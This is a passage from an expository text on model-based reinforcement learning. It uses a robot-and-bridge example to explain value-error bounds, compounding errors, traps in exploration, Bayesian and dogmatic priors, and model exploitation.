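| Total | 10.0 | 16.8 | 168.1 |

The total equals $200 - 31.9$, as it must. The slight error in the day's reward adds little to it. Almost all of it comes from the transitions, because the prediction includes the value of a future that the robot will probably not have.

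The formula also holds with the model's occupancy and the true values instead. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a bound of that type. In the model the robot makes 100 discounted crossings, and the true value of *working* is 31.9, so the reward contributes 10.0 and the transitions 158.1, for the same total of 168.1. The owners can compute the model's occupancy without sending the robot anywhere, but to use the formula they would still need to know the model's errors and the true values.

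### Bounds and the horizon

The owners cannot evaluate the exact formula, because it contains the unknown $T$. What they can hope for is a limit on the size of the model's errors, and the formula turns such a limit into a limit on the value gap. Let $\mathrm{TV}(s,a)$, the total variation distance, be half the sum of $|\hat T(s' \mid s,a) - T(s' \mid s,a)|$ over all next states. It is the transition error defined above. If real and predicted rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, no two states can differ in value by more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and so

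$$\big|\hat V^\pi - V^\pi\big| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}E_{\bar d^\pi}\big[|\hat r - r|\big] + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}E_{\bar d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big].$$

The horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ multiplies reward errors once and transition errors twice. Both kinds of error can recur on every day of the horizon, but each transition error also misplaces the robot for the rest of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast and treats reward error as the milder problem. With $R_{\max} = 2$, the factor in front of the average transition error is 180 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 19,800 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The robot's gap grows more slowly than this factor, but still quickly. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the same model overvalues the bridge by only 6.9.

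An example in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) shows that the square is not an artefact of a crude proof. The example concerns a program that imitates an expert's choices instead of an environment's transitions. On the first day, the expert chooses between two absorbing states, with rewards of 1 and −1 a day. It picks the good state with probability 0.9, and the imitator does so with probability 0.85. The choice arises only once, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ it makes up 1% of the occupancy. The average difference between the two policies is therefore 0.0005, but their values differ by 9.9. As with the bridge, a single decision with permanent consequences makes up very little of the data.

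Many textbook versions of the lemma use the largest error at any state-action pair instead of the average. This is simpler and covers every policy at once, but it is far more demanding. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) requires accuracy only along the target policy. For the bridge, a largest transition error of 0.05 and a largest reward error of 0.1 give a bound of 1,000, which is useless because no policy is worth more than 200. Using the average over the target policy's true occupancy gives a bound of 168.1, which is exactly right.

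The worst-case version fails here because it is linear. It counts an error of 0.05 on each of 100 discounted days, while the real robot stops making the error once it is lost. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual lemma is the best possible linear approximation when the model's errors are close to zero, but becomes loose when the errors or the discount factor are large, and replaces it with a tight bound. The robot's numbers follow this pattern. At $p = 0.001$ the transition part of the gap is 18.0 and the linear bound is 19.8. At $p = 0.05$ the gap is 166.4 and the bound is 990.

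### Coverage

The averages above run over the target policy's occupancy, but the data come from the behaviour policy. The most direct way to connect them is to ask how much more often the target policy visits any pair than the behaviour policy does:

$$\kappa = \max_{s,a} \frac{\bar d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\bar d^{\pi_b}(s,a)}.$$

The average error over the target policy's occupancy is then at most $\kappa$ times the average over the data. Both terms of the bound keep their form, with the data replacing the target occupancy and a factor of $\kappa$ in front. Dann and colleagues prove a general version in which $\kappa$ must hold for every policy of interest. An agent that plans needs this stronger condition because its planner can choose among many policies and tends to favour those the model overrates (model exploitation).

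If the robot always crosses, days spent working and crossing make up 16.8% of its rescaled occupancy, compared with 0.5% of the recorded days. The ratio is 33.6. Multiplying the average transition error of 0.00025 by 33.6 and by 19,800 gives 166.4 again, and the reward term supplies the other 1.7. So an error that looked negligible in the data was enough to explain the whole gap. (Strictly, $\kappa$ is infinite, because the target policy spends most of its discounted time lost and the data contain no such days. The ratio only has to cover pairs about which the model might be wrong, and the owners already know what happens to a lost robot.)

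That calculation used facts the owners don't have. They have not observed the error of 0.00025, since the model fits all five crossings perfectly. Five successes in a row are more likely than not for any $p$ up to about 0.13. They don't know the target policy's true occupancy either, because it depends on $p$. They know only that crossings make up at most 100% of it, which gives $\kappa \le 200$ and raises the bound to 1,000 even if they knew the average error.

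The coverage bound becomes uninformative once it exceeds the range of possible values. Ignoring reward errors, this happens when $\kappa$ times the average transition error reaches $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 1% for the robot. If the robot had never crossed the bridge, $\kappa$ would be infinite and no amount of accuracy on the road would help. Dann and colleagues call the guarantee void in that case.

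### Policy divergence

Another approach compares the policies themselves. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a theorem from Xu and colleagues to explain why researchers usually train models for predictive accuracy. It measures differences by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and infinite when $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows. Suppose that the model's average divergence from reality on the behaviour policy's data is at most $\epsilon_m$, and that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b)$ is at most $\epsilon_\pi$ in every state. If the rewards are known and never exceed $R_{\max}$ in size, then

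$$\big|\hat V^\pi - V^\pi\big| \le \frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_m} + \frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}.$$

(Wei and colleagues print an extra $\gamma$ in the last term, which makes little difference at $\gamma = 0.99$.)

The proof relates the target policy's true value to its predicted value through three comparisons. It compares the target policy with the behaviour policy in the real environment, then the real environment with the model under the behaviour policy, and finally the behaviour policy with the target policy inside the model. Only the second comparison involves the model's accuracy, and it is made under the behaviour policy, for which data exist. This approach is attractive because the owners can compute $\epsilon_\pi$ without knowing anything about the bridge, provided they know both policies.

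The detour makes the bound loose because the proof adds the sizes of the first and last comparisons. With a perfect model, these would cancel and the true gap would be zero. For a robot that switches from crossing on 0.5% of days to crossing every day, $\epsilon_\pi = \ln 200 \approx 5.3$, and the policy term is about 130,000. Even with a perfect model, the owners could raise the share of crossings from 0.5% to only about 0.54% while keeping this term below 200. For the model with $\hat p = 0$, the other term is infinite because that model assigns zero probability to a collapse that can happen.

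The policy term also becomes infinite whenever the target policy takes an action that the behaviour policy never takes. Since $\epsilon_\pi$ has to hold in every state, this happens even in states that neither policy visits, where the disagreement could do no harm. The theorem is most useful for small changes of policy over short horizons. Wei and colleagues also object on practical grounds that, in a complex environment, the model may be too limited to represent the truth, so that its error never falls to zero even with infinite data. They add that staying close to the behaviour policy conflicts with the usual aim of reinforcement learning, which is to improve on that policy quickly.

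### Compounding errors

Even a model with plenty of relevant data can produce bad long rollouts. In an imagined rollout, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so the model has to continue from its own mistakes. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) analyses this for environments without randomness. Let $e_t$ be the distance between the real and the imagined state after $t$ steps, when the same policy acts in both, and let every one-step prediction be off by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose that the environment magnifies a difference in state or action by at most a factor $L_f$, and that the policy turns a difference in state into a difference in action at most $L_\pi$ times as large. Then

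$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon, \qquad L = L_f(1+L_\pi).$$

At each step, the environment and the policy multiply the existing error by up to $L$, and the model adds a new error. If each one-step prediction of the robot's position is off by 1 cm, the error after 50 steps is at most about 10 cm for $L = 0.9$, 50 cm for $L = 1$, and 11.6 metres for $L = 1.1$. The paper's bound on the value error requires $\gamma L < 1$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it fails once $L$ reaches about 1.01. This condition can be too strict, because $L_\pi$ measures only how strongly the policy reacts. A policy that steers firmly back to the middle of the lane has a large $L_\pi$, but its steering might keep the real and imagined robots close together.

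In environments with randomness, the same thing happens to probabilities. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives one version of the simulation lemma for whole trajectories and another that splits the error into steps. The errors at these two scales can be very different. In the bridge example, the model's prediction for a single crossing is off by 0.05, but it assigns a probability of 100% to 100 successful crossings in a row, when the true probability is 0.6%.

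Compounding and missing coverage are easy to confuse because both produce rollouts that end up far from reality. The road shows compounding without missing coverage. Suppose the owners use a slightly cautious table, which starts every count with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After 995 safe trips, the model's estimate of the daily chance of losing the robot on the road is 1/997, when the true chance is zero. The data cover the road thoroughly and the one-step error is only 0.001. But over 100 imagined days the error builds up to a 9.5% chance of loss, and the estimated value of always taking the road is 90.9 instead of 100. Ten times as many road trips would raise that estimate to 99.0, but they would not improve predictions for the bridge, which are wrong from the first crossing.

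In some tasks, compounding seems to be the more serious problem. Janner found that models of simulated robots predicted single steps fairly well for policies somewhat different from those that had produced the data, and that more training data improved accuracy on these nearby policies. Over a 450-step rollout, however, the predicted motion gradually lost its regular, wave-like shape. The single-step results are encouraging for off-policy prediction when behaviour changes gradually and the physics is smooth. They are much weaker evidence that a model could predict a bridge collapse from records of a road, since those records may contain nothing like a collapse.

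The two problems can also make each other worse. Small errors may carry an imagined rollout into states that the data don't cover, where the next prediction can be wrong by any amount. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) describes the equivalent for robots that copy human demonstrations. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the robot's next action is likely to be worse. The paper splits the expected error into a part from states that the demonstrator visits, where good training keeps it below a fixed limit, and a part from all other states, where there is no limit. In the paper's bound, deviations early in a task also add more error, because they can affect more of the remaining steps. For a world model, the limit $\varepsilon$ in the calculation above is therefore reliable only while the rollout stays near the data. Testing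 one-step accuracy on recorded states cannot show when a rollout has moved away from the data.

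## Why both trying and avoiding a dangerous action can fail

Since road trips do not improve the robot's model of the bridge, the obvious alternative is to cross it. But the owners most need a better model when the bridge is dangerous, and then the robot is unlikely to survive a few hundred crossings. The general argument has three premises:

1. Some actions lead to traps, which are states from which the agent can never recover its former prospects.
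2. Nothing the agent has already observed tells these actions apart from harmless ones.
3. Only trying an action reveals its effects.

If all three premises hold, an agent that tries everything eventually ends up in a trap, and an agent that avoids some actions keeps any errors it has about them. Researchers have proved theorems about both failures. The third premise is the easiest to challenge.

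### The price of a direct test

Suppose the owners want to establish with 95% confidence, from crossings alone, that the chance of collapse $p$ is below 1/101, the level at which the bridge stops being better than the road. They need enough safe crossings $n$ that a bridge with a $p$ of 1/101 or more would hold $n$ times in a row with a probability of at most 5%. That requires $(100/101)^n \le 0.05$, so the robot needs 302 safe crossings.

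| True $p$ | Chance of losing the robot during the test | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | bridge |
| 0.001 | 26% | bridge |
| 0.005 | 78% | bridge |
| 1/101 | 95% | equal |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | road |

A better schedule of crossings would not help as long as the only evidence is whether the bridge holds. To reject a value of $p$ with 95% confidence, the owners need a run of successful crossings that would have only a 5% chance of happening at that value. If $p$ does have that value, the robot is lost in 95% of such tests. Raising the confidence to 99% takes 463 crossings and raises that chance of loss to 99%.

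Discounted reward does not fully account for the loss of the robot. At $p = 1/101$, crossing and taking the road are both worth 100, so a robot that maximises its value has no reason to refuse the test, although owners who also want to keep the robot do.

### Agents that keep trying

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much more general result about agents that never stop exploring. The agent has a single life with no resets, and its next observation may depend on the whole history. The set $\mathcal M$ contains every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate to any required precision. Values are rescaled between 0 and 1, where 1 means the maximum reward at every step from now on.

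A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every environment $\nu$ in $\mathcal M$,

$$V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to time $t$, and $V^*_\nu(h_t)$ is the best value any policy could achieve from that point. The weak version requires only that the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

Strong asymptotic optimality does not account for what the agent lost along the way. Suppose a robot crosses the bridge every morning, and the only possible worlds are bridges with some fixed $p$. If $p = 0$, crossing is the best policy. If $p$ is above 0, the robot is eventually lost, and from then on no policy would do any better. The robot is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal for every value of $p$, including $p = 1$. Leike and Hutter (2015) raise the same difficulty in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of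 Optimality*, noting that an agent can satisfy weak asymptotic optimality by steering into a trap.

The theorem requires one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call No Heaven. Under this assumption, the agent's value never approaches 1, so the agent can't receive near-maximal reward forever. It can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. A bridge with $p = 0$ would violate the assumption if 2 were the highest possible reward, because the robot could collect it every day.

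The theorem also relies on a definition of opportunity. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which following a fixed, computable course of action for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible, which roughly means that the agent eventually has no recognisable chance of causing it.

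For any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or reach a point where it is no longer accessible. The paper's title comes from applying this to the event "the agent is destroyed". If destruction becomes inaccessible, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer find any way to destroy itself would have lost much of its power to act. They concede that the word would not suit a chess program. The proof holds for any definition of destruction.

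Its main step is a lemma called Try Everything, which works by contradiction:

1. Pick a course of action, such as crossing the bridge, and a situation that keeps recurring, such as a working robot at the depot in the morning. Suppose that the agent crosses $n-1$ times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the true one until the $n$th crossing, after which it pays the maximum reward for ever. This world is computable, so the agent must become optimal there too.
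3. The agent never makes the $n$th crossing, so it sees the same things in both worlds and acts the same way in both.
4. In the second world, one more crossing was worth 1 every morning. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.

So the agent must cross infinitely often if it keeps getting the chance. For courses of action with several steps, the proof also uses induction on the number of steps, because an agent might keep starting a sequence without finishing it. If each separate attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $N$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. A similar theorem holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but it requires the situations to recur at a positive rate, not just infinitely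 often.

No amount of evidence about the bridge would let the agent stop crossing. However many times it has crossed, there is a possible world in which the next crossing brings permanent riches. Even if the agent had somehow learned that $p$ is 0.05, it would have to keep crossing, because a world can behave exactly like a bridge with $p = 0.05$ until the next crossing and then change.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes two theoretical agents that meet these definitions. Thompson sampling draws one possible world at random from the agent's current beliefs, acts optimally for that world over a long stretch, and then draws again. BayesExp normally maximises expected reward, but it switches temporarily to pure information-gathering whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which shrinks over time. According to Cohen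 and colleagues, every known agent of this kind tries everything in the sense of the lemma, even if the No Heaven assumption fails. Leike and Hutter criticise BayesExp for having to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

The theorem does not establish when the destruction will happen, which limits what we can conclude from it. For example, a robot that crosses the bridge on day $t$ with probability $1/t$ never stops crossing altogether. At $p = 0.05$, it is eventually lost with probability 1, yet it has an even chance of still working after about 1,500 years. With discounting, such a distant loss would have a negligible effect on the robot's value. There is some evidence that real implementations fail much sooner. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) reports that asymptotically optimal agents often fell into traps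 when tested in a small grid world. But the experimenters placed those traps, so the result cannot establish how quickly an agent would come to harm elsewhere.

### Two possible worlds are enough

A robot may not need to do well in every computable world. An engineer could leave out absurd ones, such as a world where the tenth crossing brings permanent riches. An agent that knows the laws of physics will stay the same doesn't need to keep testing them.

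Cohen and colleagues state this limit themselves. Their results cover any agent that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment". They chose this broad class to understand advanced agents in the real world, which is not a small Markov decision process with a fully visible state. If the theorem applied only to such small processes, one might expect the difficulty to disappear as AI improved. They also recount that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something enormous. In practice, people accept being nearly sure, and so give up asymptotic optimality.

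The objection is a good reason not to read the theorem as a forecast about actual robots, since designers can and do build in assumptions about the world. However, the underlying difficulty remains even if the agent has narrowed the possibilities down to two. Suppose that the bridge is either perfectly sound ($p = 0$) or certain to collapse ($p = 1$), and that nothing but crossing will tell. Let $T$ be the day of the robot's first crossing, counting from 0, with $\gamma^T = 0$ if it never crosses. If it survives, it crosses every day from then on. Its regret, the reward it loses in comparison with the best policy for that world, is

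$$\text{sound: } 200 - (100 + 100\gamma^T) = 100 - 100\gamma^T, \qquad \text{fatal: } 100 - (100 - 100\gamma^T) = 100\gamma^T.$$

The robot's regrets in the two worlds always add up to 100. The whole 100 falls in the fatal world if it crosses at once and in the sound world if it never crosses. Waiting or tossing a coin only changes the split, so the robot's regret is at least 50 in at least one of the worlds. No learning algorithm can improve on this, because the only informative observation comes from crossing, which may destroy the robot.

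Vanessa Kosoy, who works on learning theory for AI safety, centres her treatment of traps on this kind of regret. To a first approximation, she defines a trap as an action that lowers expected long-term value, which differs slightly from defining it as a state. She studies the long term by examining what happens to the agent's regret as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. Early losses therefore still count, which they would not if she considered only what the agent does after a very long time. A set of worlds is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes regret, as a share of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, go to zero in every world in the set. The two bridges are not learnable together, because their regrets add up to the whole horizon for any $\gamma$.

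On this definition, a sufficiently patient robot should treat any bridge with $p > 0$ as a trap, because the highest acceptable risk, $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$, goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With a fixed discount factor, the boundary is less sharp, and a trap is an action that loses a substantial part of the value. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.05$, crossing once and then keeping to the road has a value of 96 instead of 100, while at $p = 1$ the robot loses everything.

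Under this definition, whether crossing the bridge was a trap or just bad luck also depends on whether the owners describe their uncertainty as something the robot could have known or as chance. Suppose a hidden coin flip inside the world decides whether the bridge is sound. Then there is one world instead of two, and its best policy is the one that does best on average over the flip. A robot that follows this policy has no regret, even if it is lost on the first morning.

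Because of traps, no agent can have low regret in every possible world, so a guarantee of low regret requires an assumption about the environment or outside help. The usual assumption is that mistakes are reversible. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that if an agent can always recover from its mistakes, asymptotic optimality leads to regret that grows more slowly than time. Without recovery, regret stays high even if the agent behaves perfectly after entering a trap. Outside help can come from a mentor. Cohen and colleagues report that Kosoy obtained finite regret for an agent that copies only actions it has seen a mentor take. This result applies to worlds with finitely many visible states and requires that the mentor always have some chance of choosing the best action. Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, also leaves exploration to a mentor.

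### When a Bayesian agent crosses

Another approach is to require good results on average rather than in every possible world. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible world, and updates these probabilities as it observes. A Bayes-optimal agent follows the policy with the highest expected value, averaged over the possible worlds according to their probabilities. It explores only if the expected benefit of the information outweighs the expected loss from exploring.

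Suppose that $p$ is either 0 or 0.05, with equal probability. Always crossing is worth 200 in the first case and 31.9 in the second. The average is 116, compared with 100 for the road, so the robot crosses. Each safe crossing makes the bridge look safer and gives the robot less reason to stop. After ten safe crossings, the probability that the bridge is dangerous has fallen from 50% to 37%. If the bridge is dangerous, the robot keeps crossing until it collapses. A Bayes-optimal robot with these beliefs is therefore eventually lost with probability one half, even though its calculations are correct.

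Now let the robot start with a probability of 70% that $p$ is 0.05. Always crossing is worth

$$0.3 \times 200 + 0.7 \times 31.9 = 82.4,$$

which is less than 100. A single experimental crossing, followed by the road, is worth 97.5, and longer experiments don't pay either. So the robot never crosses. If the bridge is in fact sound, it earns 100 when it could have earned 200, and it never finds out. The switch between the two kinds of behaviour comes when the probability of the dangerous bridge is about 59.5%.

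An agent can also give up on a safe action. Cohen and colleagues construct an example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The agent initially considers it 50% likely that the second always gives 0. Otherwise, the second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, one early press of the second button raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore at first. But if it presses the second button at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the button always gives 0 rises to 102/103. Another press would then be worth less than 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the first button. The agent therefore stops exploring, even though there is no trap and each failed attempt loses only a little reward. If the second button starts giving 1 at step 150, the agent will never find out.

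Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for a Bayesian agent to stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile, given what happens to agents that never stop. That is fair if the agent's beliefs are good. But the robot at 50% and the robot at 70% have no evidence about the bridge, so their priors alone determine whether they risk everything or stay on the road permanently.

### Why the abstaining agent's errors last

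One might expect a Bayesian agent's errors to fade as evidence accumulates, and in one respect they do. Let $\mu$ be the true environment and let $\xi$ be the mixture of all the environments that the agent considers possible, weighted by its beliefs. If the agent gave $\mu$ any positive probability at the start, then for every policy $\pi$,

$$V^\pi_\xi(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1 while the agent follows } \pi.$$

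This is on-policy value convergence. Leike proves it in this form, strengthening a 2005 theorem by Marcus Hutter that showed convergence on average. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) restates the underlying fact in terms of predictions. The total variation distance between the mixture's forecast of the whole future under $\pi$ and the true distribution goes to zero.

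The reason is that the mixture includes the true environment $\mu$. If the agent's prior probability for $\mu$ is $w(\mu)$, the mixture always gives the observed history at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. Measured in logarithms, its total expected excess surprise over all time is therefore at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. Because this total is finite, the mixture cannot keep making bad predictions forever. For example, suppose the robot that starts with equal odds faces a sound bridge. Its mixture gives $n$ safe crossings in a row a probability of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.95^n$, which never falls below one half. Its forecast that the next crossing will be safe rises from 97.5% at the start to 98.1% after ten crossings and 99.8% after sixty.

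But the history contains only the actions that $\pi$ took. The same argument puts no limit on the mixture's errors about other actions, because those errors never count toward the total it bounds. Leike points out that, as a result, an agent that underrates a policy better than its own may never follow it and so never discover its true value.

The robot at 70% learns nothing about the bridge from its road trips. The predictions for a road trip are the same whether the bridge is sound or dangerous, so by Bayes' rule the trip leaves the odds unchanged. Even after a million trips, the robot still assigns a 70% probability to the bridge being dangerous. Its estimate for its own policy is correct at 100, so the on-policy error is zero. If the bridge is sound, always crossing it has a value of 200, but the robot's estimate stays at 82.4, an off-policy error of 117.6.

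Leike describes knowledge-seeking agents, which can do better because their only reward is the amount they learn. They come to predict the consequences of actions outside their own policy because they have no competing reason to leave those actions untested. However, such an agent would also cross the bridge, even if it were dangerous.

### Beliefs that prevent their own test

Leike and Hutter show how severe this problem can be for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed as a model of perfect general intelligence and that cannot run on any computer. AIXI considers all computable environments, gives simpler ones more prior weight, and always takes the Bayes-optimal action. An environment is simpler if a shorter program can produce it, so its simplicity depends on the programming language (strictly, the choice of universal Turing machine). Laurent Orseau had already proved in *Optimality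 Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that AIXI can be suboptimal. Leike and Hutter proved that, with an unlucky choice of language, AIXI can follow almost any policy.

They call the construction a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and imagine a world $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ sends it to hell, which here means a reward of 0 for ever. The new prior corresponds to the mixture

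$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. In relative terms, the threatening world has weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and the ordinary mixture has weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. While the agent follows $\pi$, both make the same predictions, so these weights never change. Deviating from $\pi$ earns nothing in the threatening world and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. As long as following $\pi$ is worth more than $\varepsilon$, the agent follows it.

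With the road as the dogma, the robot's rescaled value is 0.5, because it earns 1 a day out of a possible 2. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.4$ gives the threatening world a weight of 71%, so any deviation is worth at most 0.29. On the scale used for the bridge, that is 57, compared with 100 for the road. The robot therefore stays on the road forever and makes accurate predictions about it.

A dogma can also keep an agent's performance obviously poor. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If the dogma is a policy that gets only every third digit right, the agent will do worse than random guessing. On-policy convergence still guarantees that its predictions of its own score become accurate.

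The dogma can stop controlling the agent in two ways. If following $\pi$ goes badly enough for its value to drop to $\varepsilon$ or less, the agent has little left to lose and may try something else. And if the agent cares only about its very next reward, the threat of permanent loss cannot influence it. Such an agent predicts sequences successfully, but at the bridge it would compare today's 1.9 for crossing with today's 1 for not crossing, and cross at $p = 0.05$. Caring about later rewards helps protect an agent from real traps, but it also allows a false belief in a trap to deter it.

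Leike and Hutter say that the universal Turing machines behind these priors should count as unnatural, but it is difficult to turn that judgement into a rule because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A preference for short descriptions doesn't exclude these machines either. Translating from an ordinary language into the dogmatic one takes little more than a description of $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, and "always take the road" is a very short description. In the bridge example, a 70% belief in a 5% risk is an ordinary opinion, yet it has the same effect on the robot as a threat of hell, so the prior doesn't need to be extreme.

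The important exception is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, which contain no traps. Hutter showed that a Bayes-optimal agent becomes strongly asymptotically optimal in these environments if its horizon grows without limit. Exploration reduces reward only temporarily in them, so an agent that looks further and further ahead will eventually find it worthwhile.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* suggests a practical remedy: an initial learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to take a variety of actions. Forcing the robot across the bridge would correct a false prediction that crossing is dangerous, but it would destroy the robot if the prediction were right, so the operator needs to know something about the bridge that the robot doesn't.

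### Evidence that does not require a trial

Taken literally, the third premise is false. People know a good deal about falling from cliffs without having tried it. They have seen other things fall, they can measure the height, and other people have told them what happens. Each of these can replace a trial, but only if they assume that the evidence is related to the action.

Inspection is the simplest case to calculate. Suppose an engineer can examine the bridge without crossing it. Her method raises the alarm for 90% of dangerous bridges and, wrongly, for 10% of sound ones. The robot that began at 70% now has a way out. If there is no alarm, the probability that the bridge is dangerous becomes

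$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9} = 0.21,$$

and always crossing is worth 165. If there is an alarm, the robot stays on the road. Before anyone knows the result, the option of inspecting first is worth 122, compared with 100 for never crossing, so the owners should pay up to 22 for it. The risk has not disappeared. In 7% of cases the bridge is dangerous, the engineer misses it and the robot is eventually lost. But 7% is much better than the 70% that the robot would have faced by crossing without an inspection.

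The calculation depends on the engineer's error rates, which she can only have learned from bridges whose condition somebody eventually discovered, sometimes because they collapsed. It also assumes that this bridge resembles those. The error rates don't have to be very accurate. With the same false-alarm rate, the robot should still cross after a clear report even if the method missed half of all dangerous bridges. But if this bridge had a kind of fault that the method cannot detect, a report of "no alarm" would be nearly worthless, and the robot's records would contain no sign of that.

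Testimony lets the owners rely on trials made by others. If 302 other robots have each crossed safely once, the owners can have the same 95% confidence as after 302 crossings by their own robot, provided that the risk was the same for all of them. The operator of a large fleet can also test the crossing directly, by sending robots one at a time and stopping at the first collapse, and will lose at most one. Being lost is a trap for that robot, but the fleet can continue without it. This approach does not help when the first failure could affect everyone, as with a software update that might disable every robot at once.

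Generalisation covers the widest range of untried situations but needs the strongest assumptions. The same physical laws apply on the road and on the bridge, and most effects of a local action stay local, so experience in one place often applies in another. A robot that knew about loads and materials could predict how a bridge it had never crossed would behave. Many safe exploration methods rely on the narrower assumption that similar states and actions have similar effects, which lets an agent explore outwards from what it already knows.

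Such assumptions rule out the second world in the Try Everything proof, where everything the agent has seen is the same and only the next crossing is different. They also solve the Bayesian robot's problem, because once the road and the bridge share some unknown quantity, a road trip can change the robot's estimate for the bridge. If the same contractor built both and careless work shows up as cracks in the road, then 1,000 days without a crack are evidence about $p$. But road trips cannot confirm the connection. A robot that wrongly assumes such a connection will grow more confident about the bridge while its predictions for the road remain perfect. Evidence for the connection has to come from cases where somebody observed both the road and the bridge.

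Kosoy has sketched a more general assumption under which an agent could learn enough about each danger before meeting it. A weak learner, which rarely falls into traps, explores first. Its findings make it safe for a stronger learner to take over, and the process repeats through successive layers of the environment. The bridge's owners, for example, might start with a very light cart and increase the load in stages. Much engineering practice seems to work this way. The theory is unfinished, and Kosoy herself has doubted whether the assumption amounts to more than the agent happening to have a prior from which it can learn. The approach also fails if the bridge holds every load up to the robot's own weight and then gives way without warning.

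## Planning with an inaccurate model, and pessimism as a remedy

A planner picks the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick actions whose value the model overestimates. The robot crosses the bridge if the model overvalues it, but stays on the road and misses some reward if the model undervalues it. Researchers use the term model exploitation for choosing actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

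### How search favours the model's mistakes

Suppose that five other robots have each crossed the bridge once, that $p$ is really 0.05, and that the model uses the observed frequency of collapse. This estimate is unbiased, since its average over all possible records is exactly 0.05. But the robot has only one record, and its choice depends on which one:

- With probability 77%, all five crossings succeeded. The robot crosses, and the predicted value is 168.1 too high, as calculated earlier.
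- With probability 23%, at least one crossing failed. The model puts $p$ at 0.2 or more and values always crossing at 7.7 or less. The robot takes the road, which the model correctly values at 100.

The predicted value of the chosen plan is therefore never too low, and on average it is 130 too high.

Comparing more candidate plans makes the problem worse. Suppose ten plans are each worth 100, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The plan that looks best will have a predicted value of about 115 on average. With 1,000 such plans, the average rises to about 132. Because all the plans are equally good, the extra search increases the overestimate without finding a better plan.

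Errors also tend to be larger where there is little data. Suppose the records cover 90 of 100 equally good plans well, so that the standard deviation of the prediction error is 1 for those 90 and 20 for the other ten. The plan that looks best will then be one of the ten poorly covered plans more than 99% of the time.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, describe exploitation as a gap between the predicted and the real return:

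$$V^\pi \ge \hat V^\pi - C.$$

Here $C$ limits how far the model can overestimate the policy. For the robot with five safe crossings on record, $C$ must be at least 168.1.

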